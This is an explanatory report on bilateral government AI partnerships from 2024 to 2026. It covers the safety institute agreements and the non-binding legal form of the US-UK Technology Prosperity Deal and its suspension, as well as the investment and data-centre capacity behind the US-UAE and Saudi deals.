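# Bilateral technology partnerships and their treatment of AI safety and governance

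## What government-to-government technology partnerships are

A bilateral technology partnership is an arrangement in which two governments, or agencies acting for them, set out how they will work together on particular technologies. Since 2024, governments have signed dozens that deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Most take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which records what the two sides intend to do, usually without legal obligation. Similar documents go by other names. Canada and Germany signed a "declaration of intent" in February 2026, as CityNews reported in *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* (2026), and British and Norwegian ministers set out their plans in November 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. MoUs with nearly the same name may cover subjects as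 different as the sale of chips and data centres and laboratory tests of AI models.

### Five kinds of agreement

Broad technology MoUs cover several fields of science and industry. In the Technology Prosperity Deal, signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, the US and UK plan joint work on AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technologies. In the White House's text of the memorandum, the AI section ranges from shared research programmes to promoting exports across "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The US has since used the name Technology Prosperity Deal for agreements with Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Finland. These deals are consistent with a June 2026 observation by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the administration's international attention on AI has gone mainly to exports. China also signs broad MoUs. Its July 2025 agreement with Brazil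 sets up a joint centre for AI applications, according to Lingua Sinica, which keeps a log of Chinese AI agreements.

Compute-and-investment deals exchange access to computing power ("compute") for capital and political alignment. The leading examples are the American partnerships of 2025 with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as opening Gulf markets to American chips and cloud services and drawing Gulf money into US-led AI development. CSET also found significant gaps in their governance and oversight. The forerunner to the UAE partnership, a September 2024 announcement that the two governments would work towards an MoU on AI, had a rather different tone. ExecutiveGov's *US, United Arab Emirates to Partner on AI* (2024) lists responsible development, ethical research and shared international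 frameworks among its aims.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Agreements between these institutes are much narrower than the deals above. The American and British institutes made the first on 1 April 2024, committing to at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

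Trade agreements with digital chapters set rules for electronic commerce, data flows and sometimes software, and many of those rules are legally binding. Some governments put such rules in a separate "digital economy agreement". IISD's *Trade & Climate Tracker Methodology Note* (2026) gives the example of Singapore's agreement with EFTA, whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

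Risk dialogues between rivals have the least text and the highest stakes. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first official talks on AI, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). That November the two countries agreed that only humans, not AI, will hold authority to launch nuclear weapons, a step that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts among the new bilateral agreements on AI safety. (ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.)

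These categories describe an agreement's main purpose, but actual agreements mix them. The Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain includes a paragraph on the two testing institutes near the end of its list of AI items. The British-Norwegian statement covers commercial hosting of computers, military AI and the exchange of testing methods on one page.

### AI safety and technology protection

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Technology protection means preventing the theft, smuggling or diversion of chips, models and know-how. Governments often call both "security", which causes much confusion.

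Security measures that protect AI chips do not affect how the models running on them behave. A data centre abroad might house several thousand advanced American chips, with guards who search every vehicle, an operator who checks the chips against a register each month, and foreign staff who have passed background checks. These measures could keep every chip from smugglers while a customer uses the chips to run a new model that nobody has tested for whether it would help a stranger culture a pathogen or break into a bank. A model can also be well tested but poorly secured. A developer may test it for months and then store its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a server from which a competent thief could copy them.

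The two aims overlap in one respect: protecting a well-tested model from theft helps safety somewhat, because a thief could remove its safeguards. But this protection cannot replace testing, and specialists treat the two separately. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend separate audits of models, information security and an organisation's governance.

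Recent American partnerships tend to focus on protecting technology. Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is a US-led group of countries that coordinates on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration, which covers transport, energy, digital platforms and logistics, according to Anews in *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). A central aim is to prevent unauthorised transfer or leakage of sensitive know-how, according to Israel National News in *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The deals of October 2025 will "strengthen technology protections", according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*. For the Swedish deal, *US, Sweden Ink Technology Prosperity Deal to Boost Innovation* (Jamison, 2026) lists a dialogue on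 intellectual property, investment screening, disclosure of foreign funding and safeguards against high-risk entities, none of which concerns a model's behaviour.

Britain and Canada began a "Science of AI Safety Partnership" in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026 as a partnership on "AI security". The new version still includes regular exchanges on dangerous capabilities and testing methods, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Australia and Britain put both words in the title of their agreement, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) shows. Whichever word a partnership uses, a reader has to check what the governments want to secure. In the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, the word "safety" occurs once, in the part on nuclear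 energy. But the AI part mentions better understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities", which could well include dangerous ones.

### Evaluation, standards, accountability and enforcement

Four elements would show that two governments had made AI safety a working part of an agreement, and each can be recognised in the agreement's text.

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. A full clause on evaluation would specify who tests which models, when, and for which abilities, as well as who sees the results and what follows from a bad one. The American-British institute agreement specifies the testers and a minimum number of tests, but that minimum applies only to a publicly available model, and the published summary sets out no consequences for the results. In many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed,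 the result determines whether a developer may go on to train or release the model, and the abilities tested include cyber attack, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation.

Even the full clause would provide less assurance of safety than it seems to. Small changes in the wording of a test can shift a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a system might do harm. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model which cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that can answer biology questions may still be of no use to someone trying to make a bioweapon. An evaluation clause is still useful because it commits governments to testing, but it does not determine what the tests will find.

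A technical standard is an agreed written method. For AI models it might specify how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it may use, and how testers report failures, so that results from Seoul and Ottawa can be compared. "Metrology", a common term in the American deals, is the science of measurement. Weak clauses promise to support standards in general, as the Canadian and Korean institutes did in July 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). A strong clause would name the standard, set a date, and oblige each side to accept the other's results. The renewed British-Canadian partnership moves toward this by seeking interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of security practices. A clause on "standards" may have nothing to do with AI models. In the Finnish deal the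 word refers to telecommunications, quantum technologies and post-quantum cryptography, judging by the account in the trade publication MeriTalk.

Accountability means that an identifiable person must show what the two sides have done. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) provides a modest version of this. Each side names responsible officials within 30 days, and together they write a workplan within 180. Under the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, the governments intend to convene a working group of ministers and hold a yearly review. In both cases the officials answer to each other. An agreement with stronger accountability would also require a public report, or give a parliament or an outside auditor the right to ask questions. Under the Australia-Canada memorandum,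 the two departments instead treat the material they exchange as confidential by default and coordinate before they release general information about the work.

Enforcement is what happens when one side fails to do what it agreed to do. A tribunal may rule against it, or its partner may suspend a benefit. Australia and Canada exclude the courts and will settle any dispute by consultation. Trade agreements offer the clearest contrast. *TAPED Codebook* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025), the manual for a dataset of digital trade rules, classifies commitments by their verbs. "Shall" and "must" make a commitment hard, while "recognize the importance", "promote" and "shall endeavour" make it soft. The codebook separately records whether a party can take a provision to dispute settlement, because a duty may be legally binding even if no tribunal can rule on it.

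### The main agreements, April 2024 to November 2026

The table gives the date of signature where the sources include one, and otherwise the date of announcement, publication or meeting. It leaves out trade agreements, of which there are hundreds, and the San Francisco Declaration, which has ten signatories.

| Date | Parties | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | US, UK | Institute agreement | UK government |
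| May 2024 | US, China (Geneva talks) | Risk dialogue | Sandia National Laboratories |
| May 2024 | UK, Canada | Institute agreement | The St Kitts Nevis Observer |
| November 2024 | UK, Singapore | Institute agreement | ITU |
| November 2024 | US, China (nuclear launch) | Risk dialogue | ITU |
| 2025 | US, UAE | Compute and investment | CSET |
| 2025 | US, Saudi Arabia | Compute and investment | CSET |
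| 5 July 2025 | China, Brazil | Broad technology MoU | Lingua Sinica |
| 18 September 2025 | US, UK | Broad technology MoU | White House |
| October 2025 | US, Japan | Broad technology MoU | White House |
| October 2025 | US, South Korea | Broad technology MoU | White House |
| 14 February 2026 | Canada, Germany | Broad technology MoU | CityNews |
| 5 March 2026 | Australia, Canada | Institute agreement | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
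| 22 May 2026 | US, Sweden | Broad technology MoU | Jamison |
| 25 May 2026 | Australia, UK | Institute agreement | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| 8 July 2026 | Canada, South Korea | Institute agreement | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| October 2026 | UK, Canada (renewal) | Institute agreement | The St Kitts Nevis Observer |
| 29 October 2026 | US, Finland | Broad technology MoU | MeriTalk |
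| 12 November 2026 | UK, Norway | Broad technology MoU | Cabinet Office |

### Limits of the evidence

These are prominent agreements, mostly from governments that publish in English, and they include few of China's partnerships. They are not a statistical sample, so the number that contain a given clause would be weak evidence of how common that clause is in agreements generally.

Not every agreement's text is public. The British government released a note that "summarises key elements" of the 2024 American-British institute agreement, and Australia released an overview of its MoU with Britain. A summary may leave out a clause that the agreement contains, such as one on sharing test results, so only a full text, such as that of the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal or the Australian-Canadian MoU, can show that a clause is absent. Second-hand accounts introduce further errors, usually by making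 commitments sound firmer than they are. ITU describes the 2024 agreement as a pledge of joint "red-team exercises" (simulated attacks on a model) and shared evaluation datasets, whereas the official note describes "at least one" joint test and a general intention to share information. ITU also says that Canada followed the British model in June 2025, but the British and Canadian governments date their partnership to May 2024.

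No public dataset appears to code bilateral AI agreements clause by clause for safety terms. Several related datasets cover other agreements or projects. The TAPED dataset covers 477 trade agreements, 149 of them with dedicated digital chapters, and codes 130 items, but Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller expressly exclude non-binding agreements, which rules out nearly everything in the table above. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, score 16 trade agreements for AI-relevant rules on privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing, and data infrastructure, but not on model testing. IISD codes both binding and non-binding MoUs by provision, but its subjects are climate, energy, minerals and heavy industry. The 184 entries in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* are government-backed projects such as supercomputers and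 national language models.

Digital Policy Alert is the nearest thing to a register. It tracks digital policy in more than 50 markets (Fritz and Giardini, 2025, *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*) and gives individual MoUs their own entries. Its labels are coarse, however. It assigns the same policy area, "design and testing standards", and the same policy instrument to the Technology Prosperity Deal, which promotes exports (Digital Policy Alert, *Governments of United States and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding*), and the Australian-British institute agreement, which covers testing (Digital Policy Alert, *Australia and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding*).

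*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a better method for domestic law. It examines the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision and records confirmed absences as findings. It could therefore establish that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law and that, outside the European Union, none of the twenty imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Applying this method to agreements between governments would first require access to the unpublished texts.

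## Legal status, money and withdrawal

The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal ends with two short sections, "Operation and Discontinuation" and "Timeline for delivery", which determine how far either government can rely on the list of joint projects before them. Nothing on the list has legal force, and neither section singles out any part of it for stronger treatment, so the paragraph on the two countries' AI testing institutes is no more binding than the one on exporting chips.

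### The closing clauses of the US-UK deal

The wording of the White House text is tentative. The two governments are "Participants" who have reached "understandings" and "intend to" do things. The word "shall", which usually marks a firm commitment, never appears. The project lists are also provisional, since each one sets out what the governments intend the focus areas to include.

Under its disclaimer, the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, and the governments do not intend it to create any. The British technology minister Kanishka Narayan repeated this in January 2026 when a member of Parliament asked about the deal's legal status, calling it "a political and policy-level understanding", according to *Trade Agreements* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers.

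The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal leaves earlier agreements between the two countries unchanged and requires cooperation to fit within national legislation and international obligations. Neither government has to change a statute, regulation or tariff to comply. The law firm Hogan Lovells made much the same point in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* the day after the deal was signed, and added that the companies' investment pledges are not part of it.

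Under a one-line clause, nothing in the memorandum commits either side to spend money. The joint research programmes, shared computing time and staff exchanges between the testing institutes all depend on budgets that each government sets separately. An agency that wanted to send three model testers to London for a year would have to pay their salaries from its own budget.

Either government may discontinue the deal by written notice, without giving a reason. The two sides then agree on an end date. If they cannot, the deal ends 180 days after the notice. But the text states only that discontinuation "is expected to" begin on that date, so a government could stop all work the day after giving notice without breaking a legal duty. Changing the deal takes only a written decision by both sides.

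In the remaining clauses, the governments say they intend to convene a ministerial working group within six months to set priorities and oversee the joint projects, and to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and every year after that. BritishAmerican Business, in *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, welcomed these arrangements but regretted that the deal could not be enforced. Both deadlines run from the day the memorandum "becomes operative", not the day it was signed. It becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on formalising and implementing the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement whose general terms the two governments announced in May 2025.

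### The Japanese and Swedish versions

Japan signed its version in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The text, which the Cabinet Office of Japan published as *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, has nearly the same clauses on funds, existing agreements and exit as the British text. Its disclaimer is somewhat broader because it rules out rights and obligations under domestic as well as international law. It has no trade condition, so it took effect at once, and it requires no meetings because it has no ministerial group or yearly review.

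The White House's *Technology Prosperity Deal between the United States and Sweden* (2026) says that the May 2026 memorandum took effect when the last party signed. A joint committee is to carry it forward, but the governments left the committee's members, procedures and frequency of meetings to be decided later. Sweden also secured a clause stating that cooperation will respect "current and future" European Union law, so if the EU tightens its rules on AI, Sweden can apply them without departing from the memorandum.

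| Clause | US-UK | US-Japan | US-Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Alongside "substantive progress" on a trade deal | When both have signed | On the last signature |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Commits funds | No | No | No |
| Exit | Written notice, then an agreed date or 180 days | Written notice, then an agreed date or 180 days | Written notice, then 180 days |
| Supervising body | Ministerial working group within six months of taking effect | None | Joint committee, details left open |
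| Regular review | Yearly | None | None specified |

### What makes an international text binding

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A memorandum can therefore be a treaty if the governments meant it to create legal obligations, which courts infer mainly from its wording and the circumstances in which it was made.

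In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain in 1990 bound both states. Bahrain's minister said he had meant only to record a political understanding, but the Court held that it did not need to consider his intentions because the minutes listed commitments the two governments had accepted. To avoid binding their governments unintentionally, officials write "intend" where they would use "shall" in a treaty, and state expressly that the document is not legally binding.

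The White House calls the Technology Prosperity Deals "bilateral agreements", but Cole Donovan, a former State Department and White House science official, told McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, that they are not international agreements in the formal sense. The US already had formal science and technology agreements with Japan and South Korea, and Donovan said officials had designed the new texts not to conflict with them.

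### Why governments choose the non-binding form

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), an influential paper by the political scientist Charles Lipson, argues that governments use informal agreements to reach terms quickly and quietly, to get round the obstacles to ratification, to stay free to revise or abandon their promises, and to avoid making a formal and visible national pledge. Some of these reasons fit the AI partnerships better than others.

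Speed is a plausible reason for making the partnerships non-binding. The US signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in about six weeks, and ratifying treaties would probably have taken longer. A treaty under the US Constitution needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the British government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The argument is weaker on the American side, because presidents can also make binding "executive agreements" without a Senate vote, and the administration could probably have done so on some of these subjects.

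Agreements that are easy to revise are appealing when the subject is AI. The American institute that signed the April 2024 testing agreement with Britain had a new name and mission little more than a year later, and a treaty that specified the institute's tasks might have needed amendment.

The UN Charter requires states to register their treaties, which the UN then publishes. Non-binding memoranda do not have to be registered, so Britain and the US were free to release only a summary of their 2024 agreement. Secrecy is a better explanation for why agreements between testing institutes are non-binding than for why the Technology Prosperity Deals are, since the texts of those deals are public.

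McKenzie reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and signed the Japanese deal, said in Japan that the US rejects "global governance of AI innovation" and wants bilateral agreements instead. This explains why this administration prefers two-country deals, but not why the deals are non-binding, since two countries can also sign a treaty, usually more easily than a large group of countries can.

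### What a non-binding text can still do

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), distinguish three things that people often conflate when they call an agreement "soft": how far it binds the parties, how precise it is, and whether it empowers a third party to interpret and apply it. An agreement can be weak on one and strong on another. The Basel Committee's standards on bank capital, for example, bind no state, but they set out in detail how much capital a bank should hold, and many countries have written them into law.

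The US-UK deal is weak on legal status, money and withdrawal, but only its weak legal status follows from its being a memorandum. The governments could have included a full evaluation clause without making the text binding. In the nuclear section, they aim to complete reactor design reviews within two years and to end reliance on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The AI section has no target of that kind. The deal's legal form therefore cannot explain why the clause on the testing institutes is vague.

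Non-binding texts also give officials permission and a reason to work together. Hogan Lovells describes the US-UK deal as largely an exercise of "convening power", with the two governments encouraging agencies and companies to cooperate. Donovan compared the deals to the quantum cooperation statements of the first Trump and Biden administrations, and thought they could lead to significant collaboration if they received enough support. But he cautioned that new joint research might have to go through a full proposal and review process in each country, so tangible results could take years. McKenzie also notes that the State Department had recently eliminated the office that negotiated and oversaw thousands of scientific cooperation agreements, which is unlikely to have made follow-up easier.

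An agreement without legal force may still be backed by economic pressure. South Korea has a separate memorandum with the US on $350 billion of investment, under which Washington selects the projects and Seoul pays for them. It is not a treaty either. The threat of tariffs enforces it, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026). Such pressure favours the party with the larger market, and Britain faced it within three months of signing its technology deal.

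### The suspension of the US-UK deal

According to TechInformed, the New York Times reported in December 2025 that the US had paused work on the deal after American officials raised concerns about British digital regulation and food safety rules. Officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December. The British side said it came after Washington pushed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The next day Kratsios, citing Section III of the memorandum, wrote on X that the US hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the Economic Prosperity Deal, as quoted in News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*. TRT World reported that the British government said it was focused on restarting talks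 promptly.

Section III makes the start of the deal depend on progress with the trade agreement, without specifying which side must make that progress. Kratsios relied on it to ask for progress by Britain alone. The section also has no provision for suspension. It provides for a start, for changes by mutual decision, and for a permanent exit by written notice, and Washington's announcement was none of these. One could argue that the deal had never taken effect, so there was only preparatory work to stop, or that it had taken effect and the US paused it on a ground that is not in the text.

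This dispute has no legal consequence because the memorandum is not binding and neither government had a legal obligation to the other, though it would be a credible dispute under a binding agreement. The memorandum also does not define "substantive progress" or appoint anyone to judge it, so in practice the condition is met when both governments choose to treat it as met.

BritishAmerican Business, in *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review* (2026), recalls that its December 2025 review found some tangible results from the trade deal, though much of the deal was still aspirational. By May 2026 the British Department for Business and Trade could list a beef export quota, a pharmaceutical arrangement and an American decision to remove tariffs on whisky. Most of the items on its list are American concessions to Britain, whereas Kratsios had asked for concessions from Britain.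 The department also described trade negotiations as ongoing. Varun Chandra, a British official, had said in February that he hoped they would conclude in the first half of the year, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

The two sides resumed work under the technology deal on civil nuclear power in January, Sir Chris Bryant, the trade minister, told a parliamentary committee in a letter of 8 May, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026). He did not list AI or quantum technology as reopened. In late February, the Financial Times had reported talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit, but Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, said it could not verify the report. Narayan said in an April answer on Parallel Parliament that British ministers had hosted senior American officials in London for a meeting of the Quantum Development Group,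 so contact on quantum research continued in some form. He was answering a question about the deal's ministerial working group, and he reported no progress on the group itself.

The working group is the clearest example of the starting condition's effect. Counted from signature, its six-month deadline would have fallen on 18 March 2026, and the first yearly talks would have been due by 18 September. Because both periods begin only when the deal becomes operative, the governments could let those dates pass without missing a deadline. Bryant wrote that the group would meet once cooperation resumed in full. A month later, another answer in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) mentioned continuing talks between ministers but again did not mention the working group.

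*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival in late October as partial and the deal's future as uncertain, with talks on Britain's digital tax and online safety rules stalled. Some British politicians had already lost patience with seeking such deals. In July, Byrne's *Build, don't beg* advised the next prime minister to improve conditions for business at home rather than haggle for new deals in Washington.

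Meanwhile, Britain and the United States found another channel for some of their work on AI. In September 2026 they announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems between the British Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon's digital and AI office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Its subjects include protecting critical infrastructure and making military systems work together.

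### The testing institutes during the pause

Formally, the suspension should not have affected cooperation between the American and British testing institutes. Their agreement dates from April 2024, almost eighteen months before the Technology Prosperity Deal, and the deal leaves existing agreements unaffected. Its paragraph on the institutes refers to "advancing the partnership" between them, which presupposes that one already existed. Kratsios announced a pause in work under the deal and mentioned no other arrangement.

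The additions in the 2025 text are more vulnerable to the pause. Under the deal, the institutes are to work towards best practices in measuring AI models and to exchange staff. These plans are in the AI section, which Bryant did not include in the part that had reopened. The institutes could still do much of this under the 2024 agreement if both wanted to, because the paused memorandum does not forbid it.

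It is harder to establish whether the institutes carried on during the suspension. In December 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked the government what the suspension meant for cooperation on AI. Baroness Lloyd's reply of 2 January, on Parallel Parliament, cited advances in sharing quantum research and a joint venture on fusion, and did not mention the institutes. The omission is weak evidence either way, because a minister who wants to reassure Parliament picks recent announcements, and routine testing work seldom produces any. The pause appears to have given the institutes no formal reason to stop, but Baroness Lloyd did not say in her reply whether they had carried on.

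### South Korea's working group

South Korea had a quieter year with its deal. On 19 February 2026 its science minister, Bae Kyunghun, met Kratsios in New Delhi during an international AI summit, and two days later his ministry announced a working group to carry out the memorandum, according to Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026). MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) reports that the US State Department and the Korean science ministry lead the coordination and that the members are officials and experts from both countries. Britain's group, which has not met, was to consist of ministers, who have more authority but are harder to bring together.

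The US–South Korea working group first met in April, less than six months after the two countries signed the memorandum. It discussed its structure, goals and priorities, and planned subcommittees to identify concrete projects in AI, digital infrastructure, biotechnology, quantum technology, research security and other fields, according to MLex's *South Korea, US launch working group to implement technology-prosperity deal* (2026). The ministry did not name AI safety or model testing as separate fields, although the AI subcommittee could take them up.

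The ministry aimed to present results later in 2026 at the twelfth meeting of the two countries' joint committee on science and technology. The committee predates the technology memorandum, so the working group can report to a body that does not depend on that agreement. Washington was also pressing Seoul on trade at the time, but it had the separate $350 billion investment memorandum for that.

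## Investment, data centres and AI exports

The Technology Prosperity Deals commit no public money, but governments have announced large sums alongside them, and larger ones alongside the Gulf partnerships. These announcements tend to combine promises from three sources. Governments can offer things only a state controls, such as export permissions, quicker approval of foreign investment, or loans from a public export bank. Sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, pledge to buy assets they expect to profit from. Companies announce business plans, which they can drop if electricity costs too much or a grid connection is years late.

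### The US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled this partnership in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The official account of the agreement, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long, and the measures it describes cost neither treasury much. The US will "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1-gigawatt (GW) data centre inside a planned 5 GW cluster. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The two governments will also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the US, and will set up a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the plan.

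The data centre must meet "robust US security standards", which probably means protecting the chips. Only an undefined reference to "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" might extend to AI safety. Neither government commits to testing the models that will run in the data centre.

According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 will build the campus for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and will operate it with several American firms. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national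 security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's pledges are partly the state's.

In exchange, the UAE invests in America. The White House said the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", as Reuters reported in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The Commerce Department's framework does not include this commitment, so the agreement probably contains more than the framework discloses. As the White House worded it, the commitment depends on how much the UAE builds at home. If it builds 200 megawatts (MW) there, it must support at least 200 MW in America, but it has no obligation if it builds nothing. The wording also leaves unclear how much the UAE must contribute to each American data centre. An Emirati fund that lends a tenth of the cost of a data centre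 in Texas has arguably helped to "finance" it, and the White House did not say whether the whole data centre would then count.

In March 2025, two months before the AI partnership, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* places AI "at the center of it", but Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba also described investments in energy and manufacturing, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He said the UAE had "a trillion dollars already invested". He was probably counting all past Emirati investment in the US, since the UAE could hardly have spent that much in the fourteen months since the pledge.

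The $1.4 trillion pledge averages $140 billion a year over ten years, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. Data centres would account for only a small part of the pledge. If a gigawatt cost $30 billion, building as much capacity in America as the whole 5 GW campus would cost about $150 billion, little more than a tenth of the total. The embassy does not break down the rest.

### How many chips a gigawatt can power

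The two governments did not say in their announcements how many chips the campus would hold. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, estimated that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. That works out to 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The chip itself draws about half of that, and the rest goes to other processors, networking and cooling. At that rate, 1 GW powers about 500,000 chips and 200 MW about 100,000.

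A British project offers a check on this figure. The developers of a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, planned to run 23,040 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips on 50 MW, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. That is about 2.2 kW per chip.

Sources told Reuters in May 2025 that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 advanced chips a year. At that rate, one year's imports would supply enough chips for the campus's first gigawatt, and five years' imports would supply the whole campus. But the White House and Commerce Department statements did not mention greater access to chips, so this number was never a public commitment.

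Electricity may be harder to supply than chips. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, including about 3 by data centres, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). A data centre drawing 1 GW all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, almost three times that data-centre total. The full campus would use about 44, a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption. State-backed companies are building some of the extra supply, including a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres and a solar and battery project, due in 2027, that should deliver 1 GW around the clock.

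### What the UAE had built by late 2026

The target for the end of 2026 is 200 MW, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. The UAE Embassy gives 500 MW, but the builder, Reuters and The National all give 200 MW. Al Otaiba himself used the 200 MW figure in May, when he also confirmed that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived.

Greg Jasmin of Khazna Data Centers, which is building the site, told Khaleej Times in August 2026 that the company had enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the announcement and would still hand over capacity to customers that year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described the first 200 MW as almost finished, but The National wrote on 27 October that the progress of the first phase was unclear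 and that everything beyond it was still only planned. Jasmin has an interest in sounding confident, but his details about the buildings are specific enough to make a first delivery around the turn of the year plausible.

The other four gigawatts may never be built on one campus. In March 2026, after the US and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. Most of the project will probably become a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground, with air defences and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, and large training runs work best when chips are close together, so The National expects spreading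 out the sites to raise costs and possibly reduce performance.

### Saudi Arabia and France

The US and Saudi Arabia signed their Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in Washington on 19 November 2025. It covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure, applications and "high-value investments", according to the Saudi Press Agency's account in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025). The plan is to use the kingdom's land and energy for clusters of data centres that serve customers at home and abroad. The account contains nothing about testing models. It also contains no figures for capacity or investment and no deadline, so it would be hard to show that either side had failed to meet its commitments.

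Emirati money is also going to Europe. In February 2025 France and the UAE announced a framework for an AI campus in France with up to 1 GW of capacity and €30 billion to €50 billion of investment. That May the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French developer Mistral AI and the American hardware partner Nvidia announced a joint venture to build a campus near Paris. Both states have an investor in the venture, so they have more at stake in whether the campus is built than Britain has in the plans of Microsoft or Google.

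### The £31 billion beside the US-UK deal

Two days before Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, the British government announced that American technology firms were committing £31 billion to Britain. The government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists the pledges by company, and those with a stated sum add up to about £31.4 billion.

| Company | Pledge | Purpose |
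|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and ongoing operations |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centre capacity and operations |
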